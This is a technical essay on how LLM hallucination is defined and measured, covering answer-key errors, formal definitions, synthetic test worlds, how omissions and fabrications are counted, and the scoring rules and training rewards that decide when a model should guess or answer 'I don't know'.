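This is not an error rate for SimpleQA as a whole, because it includes ambiguous questions, whose answers in the key aren't necessarily wrong. Haas and colleagues had also selected the 1,218 questions to favour those that three leading models all got wrong, and a question with a wrong key is likely to be among them. But the 12% leaves out questions that they repaired and kept. The true rate of plain errors could be well below 12%, but the audit doesn't report it.

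As the 145 questions went, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 56.5. The model had not changed.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong for 50 out of 1,000 single-fact questions. A model that answers every question correctly then has a total cost of 100, the same as a model that makes 50 real errors against a perfect key. A model that learned the same mistakes as the labeller, from the same web pages, would have a lower cost than the model that answers every question correctly.

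Checking every label by hand takes a lot of work. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a less laborious procedure for benchmarks that test whether a model can judge a statement against evidence. Four language models flag examples whose labels look doubtful, and people then examine the models' reasoning. The resulting ClearFacts dataset contains the examples with wrong labels corrected and ambiguous cases removed, while GrayFacts contains only the ambiguous cases. Separating them makes sense because changing an ambiguous example's label wouldn't make it less ambiguous. However, the procedure will probably miss a wrong label if none of the four models flags it.

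### Three ways of defining the truth

Theorists have dealt with these difficulties in different ways, and some have assumed them away. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) set aside what correctness means in the real world and assume a function f that gives exactly one correct output for every possible input. For the input "Is shark a fish or mammal?", the output is "Fish." By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

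Taken literally, this definition is much stricter than the hallucination cost. "A shark is a fish" differs from "Fish." and so counts as a hallucination, as does "I don't know". The definition treats all departures from f as equally bad, even when an answer is partly right.

This simplicity gives Xu and colleagues a short proof. They take any collection of models that a program could list one after another, including each model at every stage of its training, and they also list all possible inputs. They then choose f so that the correct output for input 1 differs from model 1's output, the correct output for input 2 differs from model 2's, and so on down both lists. Every model is then wrong about at least one input. If the correct output for input 10 differs from the outputs of all of the first ten models, and likewise for every other number, then each model is wrong about infinitely many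 inputs. The proof also applies to any single model, because one model is a list of length one.

Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable in practice, since their formal world is part of the real one, but this doesn't follow from the proof alone. They built f to contradict the models, and nothing shows that the true answers to people's questions also contradict them. The proof establishes that no model is right in every conceivable world, which leaves open whether a model could be right about birthdays in this one. They also make a more practical argument about tasks that need more computing time than a model has.

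Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible responses into valid and erroneous ones, which they say avoids the problem of defining hallucination. This allows a question to have more than one correct answer, so "Fish." and "A shark is a fish" can both be valid. But to measure hallucination, somebody still has to label each response as valid or erroneous, which raises the same problem of definition.

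Liu and colleagues want evaluators to write such decisions down. In the June 2026 revision of their paper, an evaluation has to specify three things:

- a reference world, which fixes what is true and can be a document, a database or a running program
- a view, which is the part of that world the model can see
- a conflict policy, which determines which source wins when sources disagree

Given these, each claim is true, false or unknown. An ordinary answer key is a special case in which the world never changes and you check a claim by looking it up.

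In their opening example, a model receives a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street in London. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. Someone who works on summarization might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

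The hallucination cost also gives opposite results depending on the reference. If the passage is the reference, T(q) contains one fact, the address. The reply omits it and asserts two facts that are not in T(q), that Holmes is fictional and that he has no real address, so its cost is 3. If the real world is the reference, and T(q) contains those two facts, the same reply has a cost of 0. The plain answer "221B Baker Street" has a cost of 0 if the passage is the reference and 3 if the real world is. Many readers would prefer a reply that gives the address in the stories and mentions that Holmes is fictional. Its cost is 1 with the passage as the reference and 2 with the real world, so it is never the best-scoring answer of the three, whichever reference the labeller chooses.

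A reference can be stated explicitly and still be wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that open questions have no complete reference world, that conflict policies can be subjective, and that their approach tests consistency with a chosen reference rather than absolute truth. Karpowicz makes the same concession when he relies on labels, but here other people can inspect the choices. Liu and colleagues' definition also doesn't penalise omissions, so it doesn't help labellers with one of their hardest tasks, deciding which true facts a complete answer should contain.

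### Worlds with a complete answer key

When the truth is hard to establish, one solution is to build a small world and ask the model about it. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of world: gridworlds, where a character moves through rooms with doors, objects, fires, floods and pressure plates; chess positions; and recorded sessions of an agent working at the Linux command line.

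In the gridworlds and in chess, a program holds the complete state and calculates the answer to each question. The board and the rules determine whether White can capture the black queen in one move, for example, so no labeller has to look anything up. If the program has no record of a key in a room, there is no key there. The closed-world assumption is therefore true by construction in these settings, although it is doubtful for films and breakthroughs.

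The designers can also decide what the model sees and which source it should trust. In some gridworlds, notice boards contradict what the character has observed, and the rule is to trust the observation. Liu and colleagues report that models consistently trusted the notices instead. Some chess questions show the position both as a diagram and in a one-line notation with two pieces swapped.

The table shows how often four of the models gave a wrong answer in the gridworlds. The last column covers questions that test whether a model recognises the limits of its evidence. The correct answer to some of these questions is "can't determine".

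| Model | All questions | What is visible now | What it saw earlier | Cause and effect | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 5.9% | 25.3% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 20.1% | 3.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 47.4% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.1% | 34.9% | 39.0% | 30.9% | 5.1% |

GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall rate of the models that Liu and colleagues tested. It made almost no mistakes about what was in front of it, but got about a quarter of the cause-and-effect questions wrong, where it had to work out what an action would lead to. Kimi K2.6 got nearly half of those questions wrong, although its overall rate was only 9.3%. More reasoning did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6 got 25.2% of the cause-and-effect questions wrong with extended thinking, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and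 20.1% without it.

Such a benchmark can isolate the effect of how the world is presented to the model, because the truth stays the same when the presentation changes. GPT-5.5's error rate was 1.1% when it received a list of objects and 3.1% when it received a map drawn in text characters. With an ordinary answer key, an evaluator who reworded the material couldn't be sure that the correct answers were unchanged.

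These rates are hard to apply to other settings. Each question has a short answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no, a number or a location, so scoring doesn't require extracting claims or deciding which facts a complete answer includes. The benchmark also uses one name for failures that probably have different causes. A model that mispredicts where a flood will spread has reasoned badly from facts it was given, while a model that invents a birthday never had the fact.

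The command-line sessions are more realistic, but their answers are less reliable. GPT-5.4 wrote the 529 questions and their answers from records of what had changed on the computer. Liu and colleagues kept only questions with the top score for answerability and a high score for difficulty. They describe the labels in all three kinds of world as free of human or model annotation. This is clearly true where a chess engine or a simulator computes the answer, but less clear where a language model wrote the question. About a third of the command-line questions test how a model handles changing facts, by checking whether it relies on an outdated value after a later command has changed it.

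Miao and Kearns used a known set of truths for a different purpose, to test the link between hallucinations and monofacts, their name for facts that appear only once in the training text. In full, the bound behind the birthday example is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of monofacts − miscalibration − two small correction terms

Miscalibration is the gap between the probabilities a model assigns to statements and how often they actually occur. Nobody can check this bound for a commercial assistant, because that would require a list of every true statement it could make. Miao and Kearns made such a list from a film database and decided how often each fact would appear in the training data.

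The simplest models Miao and Kearns tested were bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. After "science fiction", such a model picks a year from any of the science-fiction films in its training data, so it can easily attach the year of *Interstellar* to the cast of *Dune: Part Two*. When the share of monofacts in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This supports the predicted link, but hallucinations grew only half as fast as monofacts. The bound can hold at the upper end only if miscalibration was close to 50% or more, and miscalibration did increase along with the monofacts in their experiments.

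They then fine-tuned small versions of T5 and GPT-2, two older language models, on 10,000 invented biographies. In one experiment with the smallest T5 model, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times each near the end of training. Hallucinations fell by roughly 40%, and the model was no worse at completing sentences such as "her birthday is". In GPT-2, however, repetition at the end of training increased hallucinations, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns caution that they studied only structured facts about people and that other kinds of fact may behave differently.

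Even with a perfect list of truths, the result depends on what the evaluator counts. The hallucination rate in these experiments is the share of generated statements that are false, so true statements that the model never produces don't affect it. A model that wrote only the few biographies it had seen ten times would have a rate of zero, although it left out nearly everything on the list. Miao and Kearns warn of this danger, since repetition could make a model prone to bring up the repeated facts.

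## Whether and how to count missing facts

Researchers disagree about whether leaving something out is a kind of hallucination. In Karpowicz's definition, a missing fact adds to the cost, as a fabricated one does. He also considers only costs that fall whenever a reply gains a missing relevant fact. An evaluator can therefore treat some relevant facts as less important than others, but can't ignore any of them.

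Liu and colleagues propose a unified definition under which an output counts as hallucinated only if it contains a false claim, so a model that stays silent never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues take a similar position. In their model of arbitrary facts such as birthdays, each question has exactly two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". They point out that it would be easy to build a model that never hallucinates by giving it a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a model would have an error rate of zero, but its hallucination cost would be 1 on nearly all single-fact questions, because nearly all of them would be outside the database.

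Neither group thinks silence is good enough. Kalai and colleagues want evaluations to reflect both the accuracy and the comprehensiveness of a response, but they argue that accuracy has to weigh more if the aim is to reduce hallucination. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that doesn't know a web page has a "Submit" button. If the agent admits that it is unsure how to complete the task, it avoids a false claim but still fails the task. They would classify that failure as something other than hallucination.

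So the dispute is partly about what "hallucination" means, but it still matters to anyone reading a published hallucination rate, because the same model can look excellent or useless depending on whether the rate includes omissions.

The best reason to count missing facts is that an omission can mislead as much as a falsehood. Suppose a doctor asks a model to summarise a patient's record before prescribing an antibiotic. The summary lists the patient's conditions and medicines correctly but leaves out a penicillin allergy, so the doctor will probably conclude that the patient has no allergies worth mentioning. That could do far more harm than an invented case of hay fever, although a plain count adds 1 for either mistake. The summary seems to fit Liu and colleagues' informal description of hallucination as a mismatch between the world an output implicitly describes and the reference world.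 Their formal definition doesn't cover the omission, because it applies only to claims that the output expresses.

The argument against combining fabricated and missing facts in a single total is that they have different causes and remedies. A hallucination cost of 6 could mean six fabricated facts or six missing ones. A developer might respond to fabricated facts by training the model to abstain more often, which would make omissions worse. Evaluators can answer most of this objection by reporting both counts next to the total.

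A fact can be missing from a reply because the model doesn't have it or because the model left it out. In the example of the talks between countries A and B, the model that abstains lacks the outcome but has the other two facts. A search tool could supply the outcome, but only different training or instructions would get the model to state the other two. Karpowicz's condition for the best answer reflects this difference, because it compares only replies that the model could build from knowledge it has or can derive. The lowest cost this model can reach is 1, so 2 of the 3 points for full abstention come from leaving out facts it has. To do this calculation for a real model, an evaluator would have to find out which facts the model has, which is much harder than reading its reply.

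### What happens when only fabrication counts

Suppose a model could make ten claims in reply to a question whose ground truth contains twelve facts. Four of the claims each have a 95% chance of being correct, three each have a 70% chance, and three each have a 40% chance. Each correct claim matches a different fact in the ground truth. The table gives the expected results for replies of different lengths.

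| Claims in the reply | Fabricated | Missing | Share of claims correct | Cost J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 | n/a | 12 |
| The surest four | 0.2 | 8.2 | 95% | 8.4 |
| The surest seven | 1.1 | 6.1 | 84% | 7.2 |
| All ten | 2.9 | 4.9 | 71% | 7.8 |

Suppose a model has seven claims it considers more likely to be right than wrong, and it is 95% sure of the strongest. If an evaluator counts only fabricated facts, an empty reply gets the best score. If the evaluator uses precision, the share of the response's facts that are correct, the model does best by making only the strongest claim. Under the hallucination cost, it does best by making all seven, because adding a claim lowers the expected cost whenever the claim is more likely to be right than wrong. Training a model against fabrication alone is therefore likely to shorten its answers.

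Experiments with short questions show the same trade-off. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training models with a reward for saying "I don't know" when uncertain. Adjusting that reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. Moderate rewards significantly reduced incorrect responses without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

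Missing facts can be harder to notice in long answers. A user who reads "I don't know" can see that something is missing, but a biography with its five least certain claims removed may look complete. The hallucination cost counts both kinds of gap the same way.

One remedy is to add a term to the training reward that measures detail, such as the number of supported claims. But a model could then increase its reward by padding its answers with trivial truths. To prevent this, the term would have to count only facts that belong in the answer, so the developer would need a list of those facts.

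### Finding out what is missing

To measure precision, an evaluator checks the claims in the reply. Recall, the share of the correct facts that the reply contains, is harder to measure because the reply doesn't show which facts it left out. Evaluators have tried several substitutes for a complete list of the correct facts.

The simplest is a target number. Wei and colleagues used one in 2024 for LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, which they graded with SAFE. Let S be the number of supported facts in an answer, N the number of unsupported facts, and K the number of supported facts that a user supposedly wants. Then:

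precision = S / (S + N)

recall at K = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low.

Bang and colleagues summarise results for long-outdated models. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest at both values of K, with 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. The answers were the same, so the drop of almost 29 points came entirely from the larger target. An evaluator who looked only at precision would have preferred Claude 3 Haiku, which had the highest at 92.8%, but it scored only 73.5 at K = 64. Solving the formula for S suggests that Haiku's answers contained about 40 supported facts on average, compared with about 90 for GPT-4 Turbo.

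The choice of K can also reverse the ranking of two answers, such as a short one with 20 supported facts and 1 unsupported fact and a long one with 60 supported and 20 unsupported facts.

| K | F1@K, short answer | F1@K, long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97.6 | 85.7 |
| 25 | 87.0 | 85.7 |
| 30 | 78.4 | 85.7 |
| 64 | 47.1 | 83.3 |
| 178 | 20.1 | 46.5 |

The short answer scores higher up to K = 25, and the long one scores higher from K = 26. The long answer contains twenty times as many unsupported facts, so a user who cares about errors might reasonably disagree with the ranking at K = 64.

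In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that using the same K for every question can overestimate coverage for simple questions and underestimate it for complex ones. Their objection to a fixed K is sound, but the errors more often go in the opposite direction. With K set to 64, a complete answer to a simple question with only 8 relevant facts has a recall of 8/64, or 12.5%, while an answer that gives 64 of the 300 facts relevant to a complex question has a recall of 100%. Coverage of a simple question is overestimated only if the answer reaches K by including supported but unnecessary facts.

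Their alternative is FactRBench, a benchmark of 1,096 questions, each with a list of reference facts. They took 649 questions from real conversations with language models and 447 from four moderated Reddit forums, including r/askscience and r/AskHistorians. They removed questions with too many valid answers to list completely, such as a request for the top ten restaurants in Tokyo.

For the Reddit questions, they extracted the reference facts from human-written answers. Each question needed at least two answers of 70 words or more with over 35 upvotes. The other questions had no human answers, so they asked four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B) to answer them, extracted the facts from all four answers, checked each fact against Google results, and pooled the supported ones. Recall is the share of the reference facts that appear in a new answer.

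The quality of the list depends on the extraction. Four annotators examined 451 facts from SAFE's extractor and found 12.7% incomplete, about half of them because the extractor had omitted a condition. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extracted fact left out the condition. An evaluator who put that fact on a reference list would mark careful answers as incomplete. VeriFact therefore adds a step in which language models look for such gaps and repair them.

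Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models. Larger models in the same family generally had better precision and recall, but the models with the highest precision did not necessarily have the highest recall. The largest open-weight models came close to the closed models on precision, but the closed models tended to have higher recall, a difference that a ranking by precision alone would not show.

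The hallucination cost awkwardly counts a true fact as fabricated if it isn't on the reference list. FactRBench avoids this by checking precision against web pages and using the list only for recall.

A pooled list leaves out any fact that all four models overlooked, so no later model can lose points for omitting it. The size of the list also depends on how much the pooled answers overlap. Suppose each of four answers contains 30 true facts and no false ones, and 10 of those facts appear in all four answers while 20 appear only in that answer. The pool then contains 90 facts, and each answer has a recall of 33% and a hallucination cost of 60. If the evaluator kept only facts that at least two answers mention, the list would shrink to 10 and each answer would have a recall of 100%, but its hallucination cost would still be 20 because of the true facts that are not on the list. FactRBench keeps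 every supported fact, so a concise answer will tend to have low recall even if it contains everything the user needed.

To create an expert rubric, a specialist lists the points a good answer should make and weights each by importance before seeing any answers. For the patient's record, the penicillin allergy might be worth 10 points and a childhood fracture 1. The current version of Karpowicz's definition allows for such weights. Rubrics take a lot of expert work, and evaluators still need a separate check for false claims because nobody can list every possible fabrication in advance.

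A rubric can also encourage fabrication if it rewards helpfulness more than accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in their 2025 paper and found that only WildBench gave any credit for "I don't know". WildBench uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10 with a rubric. They concluded from the rubric's wording that an abstention may still score lower than a "fair" answer containing hallucinations.

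### Breadth against hallucination

Better lists would make omissions easier to measure, but some theoretical results suggest that models can't always avoid both omissions and inventions. Kalai and colleagues discuss work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan on the conflict between consistency (never producing an invalid statement) and breadth (being able to produce the full range of valid ones). In this work, a "language" is a set of valid statements. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or be unable to produce some valid ones.

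The archive of letters from the earlier discussion of hallucination detectors illustrates the difficulty. This time the model itself receives the true statements one at a time, and it may revise the set of statements it can generate after each one.

The same kind of adversary defeats it by introducing each new letter only after the model has limited itself to the letters it has seen. The letters never end, but the model keeps returning to a finite list that omits infinitely many true statements. If the model stopped returning to such lists, it would make false statements in one of the finite archives.

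It is easy to avoid either fabricating facts or missing them if a model doesn't have to avoid both. A model that only repeats its training data never outputs anything false, but it misses every letter that wasn't in that data. It could instead generate the claim that each possible letter exists, which would include all the true claims but also some false ones for any finite archive.

This trade-off concerns everything a model could output, while the hallucination cost applies to one reply. A model could lack breadth and still answer a particular question completely, for example if the question concerns only letter 1. The result therefore doesn't imply that any given reply must have a positive cost, but it makes it less plausible that a model trained only on true examples could learn to be both complete and free of error on every subject.

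### What a limited memory must accept or forget

Even a model trained on every relevant fact may not have room to store them all exactly. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a model that must distinguish a finite set of known facts from a far larger set of plausible falsehoods. The facts, like phone numbers, have no pattern from which the model could infer them. Everything outside the known set counts as false, which removes any uncertainty about facts the model hasn't seen. The model assigns each statement a confidence between 0 and 1, and they ask how few bits of memory it needs per fact.

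The problem resembles the design of a Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970 that checks whether an item belongs to a set. It takes up less space than a full list of the set's items, but it sometimes accepts an item that isn't in the set.

Guo and Li measure errors with log-loss, a standard training objective that heavily penalises confident mistakes. They prove that, when facts are rare among plausible statements, there is only one optimal way to use a limited memory. The model gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives most falsehoods a confidence of 0, but gives a share q of them exactly the same confidence as the facts. The memory this requires is

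bits per fact = log₂(1/q)

One way to see where the formula comes from is to imagine a long numbered list of random sets, each containing a share q of all plausible statements. A given set contains all n facts with probability qⁿ, so finding one that does means searching about 1/qⁿ sets. Recording that set's number takes n × log₂(1/q) bits, or log₂(1/q) per fact. The model can then accept everything in the set, which includes all the facts but also a share q of the falsehoods.

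With 10 bits per fact, the model accepts about 1 falsehood in 1,000. Each further bit halves that share. A stricter confidence threshold can't exclude the accepted falsehoods without also excluding the facts, because both have the same confidence.

A model can also reduce the number of falsehoods it accepts by forgetting some facts. For a model that simply accepts or rejects each statement, let m be the share of facts it rejects and f the share of falsehoods it accepts. The minimum memory is then

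bits per fact = (1 − m) log₂((1 − m)/f) + m log₂(m/(1 − f))

The table applies this formula to a million facts among a billion falsehoods, with 10 bits per fact.

| Facts forgotten | Falsehoods accepted | Number forgotten | Number accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,024 | 0 | 977,000 | 977,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 3,200 | 100,000 | 315,000 | 415,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 10,800 | 200,000 | 92,000 | 292,000 |
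| 50% | 1 in 4.2 million | 500,000 | 240 | 500,000 |

If missing facts carry no penalty, the model should forget as much as possible. If accepted falsehoods carry no penalty, it should forget nothing and accept nearly as many falsehoods as there are facts. When both errors have the same weight, as in the plain hallucination cost, the best of these four options is to forget a fifth of the facts and accept some falsehoods. Under the formula, a model that accepts no falsehoods needs unlimited memory unless it rejects every fact.

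To avoid hallucinating by abstaining, a model has to distinguish the facts it has stored from those it hasn't, and this also takes memory.

Guo and Li tested the theory by training small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models had to tell these "facts" from other random strings. As predicted, they gave some false strings the same high confidence as the true ones. For a model with one parameter per fact, the learned distributions of confidence needed only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the same error rates. The models stored close to 2 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per fact, the formula gives q = 1/4, so even a perfectly efficient model would accept a quarter of all false strings. Storing the strings exactly would take about 58 bits each.

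Guo and Li also varied how heavily the training penalised errors on facts compared with errors on falsehoods. With more weight on the facts, the models recalled them better but became much more likely to accept false strings. Past a certain point, small gains in recall came with disproportionately large increases in false acceptances. They therefore advise developers to emphasise rejecting falsehoods during training. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that accuracy should weigh more than completeness, at least for facts without a pattern.

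Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, on 10,000 facts produced the same relationship. The facts in each run were either all random 13-digit numbers or all real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Across twelve runs, the information in the models' confidence scores was 14–22% above the theoretical minimum. Pretraining made learning faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off.

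The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It concerns judging whether a statement is true, and a model that wrongly accepts a statement when asked may never produce it unprompted. It also doesn't apply to facts a model can infer from others. It limits only what the model stores internally, so a model that looks facts up in an external database can avoid the trade-off. Guo and Li give this as a reason retrieval reduces hallucination.

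## When the cost favours guessing over saying "I don't know"

A model that is unsure of a fact can state it anyway or abstain. The hallucination cost scores both options, which determines how sure the model should be before it answers. The derivation below applies the definition directly and does not come from Karpowicz's paper.

Recall that for a question with one correct fact, such as a birthday, a right answer costs 0, "I don't know" 1 and a wrong answer 2. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected cost of answering is

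0 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2(1 − p)

Answering has a lower expected cost than abstaining, which costs 1, when the probability p of being right is greater than 1/2. The guessing threshold is the probability above which this holds, here 1/2. A model that picks one of 365 dates at random has an expected cost of almost 2, so it should abstain. A model that has narrowed the birthday down to two dates, one slightly more likely than the other, should answer, although it will be wrong nearly half the time.

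An evaluator who minds fabrications more than omissions can weight them differently. Let each fabricated fact cost a and each missing fact cost b (earlier, these letters stood for numbers of facts). Abstaining then costs b, and a wrong answer costs a + b. Answering has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p)(a + b) < b, or equivalently p > a/(a + b)

If a fabrication costs three times as much as an omission, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If a fabrication costs nine times as much, that threshold rises to 90%. If fabrications cost nothing, the threshold is 0, so the model should always guess.

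### One claim in a long answer

The same threshold applies when a model decides whether to add one more claim to a biography. A correct claim removes one missing fact, which lowers the cost by b. A wrong claim adds one fabricated fact, which raises the cost by a, and leaves the number of missing facts unchanged. The expected change in cost is (1 − p)a − pb, which is negative when p > a/(a + b).

Expected costs add up, so the model can decide whether to include each claim separately, even if its claims tend to be right or wrong together. In the earlier example with ten possible claims, the expected cost was lowest when the model included the seven that were more likely right than wrong. If a fabrication cost three times as much as an omission, the expected cost would be lowest with only the four that were 95% likely to be right.

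"Right" here means that the claim matches a ground-truth fact the reply has not yet stated, so the chance that the labeller left a true claim off the list lowers p.

Just above the threshold, answering has only a slightly lower expected cost than staying silent. Suppose a question has 20 correct facts, and for each of them the model has a claim with a 55% chance of being right. Saying nothing has a cost of 20 under the plain count. Making all 20 claims has an expected cost of 18, from nine fabricated and nine missing facts. Answering therefore lowers the expected cost by 2, but the user gets, on average, nine false claims stated in the same tone as eleven true ones, and many users would prefer no answer.

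When the possible claims exclude one another, a low threshold can give the lowest cost to a reply that contradicts itself. Suppose a fabrication costs a = 1 and an omission costs b = 9, so the threshold is 10%, and the model knows that a birthday is one of five equally likely dates. Abstaining costs 9, and naming one date has an expected cost of 8. Asserting all five dates costs only 4, because exactly one of them is right. This can't happen with equal weights, since two incompatible claims can't both be more likely true than false.

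### Test scores with the same threshold

Subtracting the cost from 1 turns it into a score of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Kalai's group discusses this rule in its *Nature* paper as the "net score", right answers minus wrong ones.

In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues give a version for any confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Substituting the threshold a/(a + b) for t reduces the penalty to a/b, the cost of a fabrication relative to an omission. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 therefore have penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The preprint prints 2 as the penalty for 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

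Terven and colleagues use different numbers with the same effect. For a threshold τ, a right answer earns 1 − τ and a wrong one loses τ. This score equals b minus the hallucination cost when a = τ and b = 1 − τ.

| Scoring rule | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination cost (lower is better) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Net score | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Kalai and colleagues, t = 0.75 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
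| Terven and colleagues, τ = 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | 75% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Unlike the other measures, it counts only omissions, since a wrong answer and an abstention both fail to supply the correct fact. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a rule, whatever the model believes about the answer. This is because an abstention always scores 0 and at least one possible answer scores 1, so some answer must have a positive expected score.

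"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares language models to students who bluff in exams. Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, discourage bluffing by deducting marks for wrong answers, and their instructions explain the marking.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test and both know 40 of the answers. One model guesses on the other 60 and gets 10% right, for a total of 46 right and 54 wrong. The other abstains on all 60. The guesser has an accuracy of 46% and a mean hallucination cost of 1.08. The abstainer has an accuracy of 40% and a mean cost of 0.60.

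| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guesser's total | Abstainer's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 46 | 40 |
| 1 (net score) | −8 | 40 |
| 3 | −116 | 40 |
| 9 | −440 | 40 |

The guesser scores higher only when the penalty is below 1/9, the value for a 10% threshold. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would place the guesser six points ahead, even though it gave 54 false answers and the other model gave none. If the developer then taught the guesser to abstain, it would drop down the leaderboard.

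### Leading models under a penalty

For the *Nature* paper, Kalai's group tested four frontier models on the 4,326 questions of the original SimpleQA. They scored the answers at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and compared prompts that stated the scoring rule with prompts that didn't.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four unmitigated models scored below a program that answers "I don't know" to every question, which scores zero. A model scores below zero at a penalty of 3 if fewer than 75% of its attempted answers are right, and at a penalty of 9 if fewer than 90% are.

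The heavier penalty also makes errors in the answer key more serious. If a tenth of the key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would gain 90 points and lose 90 on every 100 questions, the same score as answering none. Errors in the key can hardly explain the result at a penalty of 3. More than a quarter of the key would have to be wrong for a perfect model to score below zero, and Haas and colleagues removed only about 12% of the questions they examined.

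The mitigation in the experiment was the consistency check mentioned earlier, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The check can't catch an error that the model makes both times. It reduced wrong answers but also right ones, so judged by accuracy alone, it made the models look worse. When wrong answers are penalised, the check raises the score if the number of wrong answers it prevents, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the number of right answers it loses. For example, a check that prevents 15 wrong answers and loses 5 right ones lowers the total by 5 points under accuracy but raises it by 10 under the net score and by 40 at a penalty of 3.

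Artificial Analysis already uses the net score on a public leaderboard. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes the test, which has 6,000 questions and penalises wrong guesses but not refusals. Its index runs from −100 to 100, where 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. If every reply is right, wrong or an abstention, an index of 0 corresponds to a mean hallucination cost of 1, the same as if the model always abstained.

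Most models did worse than that when the test appeared. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only 4 of 40 models had a positive index, and that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest, at 13. The leaders reached similar totals in different ways. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Anthropic's models did well because they seldom hallucinated, while OpenAI's and xAI's relied more on getting many answers right.

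The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, instead of abstaining, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. On an Artificial Analysis results page from 2026, since superseded, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. A single model with both figures would have an index of about 50. If it had the same accuracy but guessed on every question it didn't know, its index would be 14.

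The current version of the test calls the index a "Net Score". The leading score of 54 that Tom's Hardware reported corresponds to a mean cost of 0.46, far better than constant abstention. A model with that score has at most 23 wrong answers per 100 questions, since it must have 54 more right answers than wrong ones. At a penalty of 3 it would still total at least 8 points, so it would still do better than always abstaining. At a penalty of 9 it might do worse, because its total could be anywhere from −130 to 54 depending on how often it abstains. The test's questions differ from SimpleQA's, so this result is only loosely comparable with the *Nature* result.

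### Training with three rewards

If models guess because tests and training reward it, changing the reward should change the behaviour. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for each response and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earned more. The reward was +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This equals 1 minus the hallucination cost. For comparison, the same models were also trained with a two-way reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for either a wrong answer or abstaining.

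During training, the model writes several responses to the same question, and the method compares each response's reward with the group's average. Suppose one response abstains and another invents an answer. Both receive −1 under the two-way reward, so training doesn't favour either one, whereas the three-way reward gives the abstention a higher score. As training went on, abstention became more common in groups that contained only abstentions and wrong answers, and less common in groups with at least one right answer. Under the two-way reward, abstention fell almost to zero.

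The table gives averages over four question sets for Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now dated model, which was given retrieved documents. The mean cost can be calculated from the other columns.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 1.16 |
| Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 0.96 |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 0.74 |

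The two-way reward produced almost 8 points more right answers than the three-way one, but also 29 points more wrong answers, or nearly four extra wrong answers for each extra right one. The two-way model is therefore better only if a wrong answer is less than about a quarter as bad as a right answer is good.

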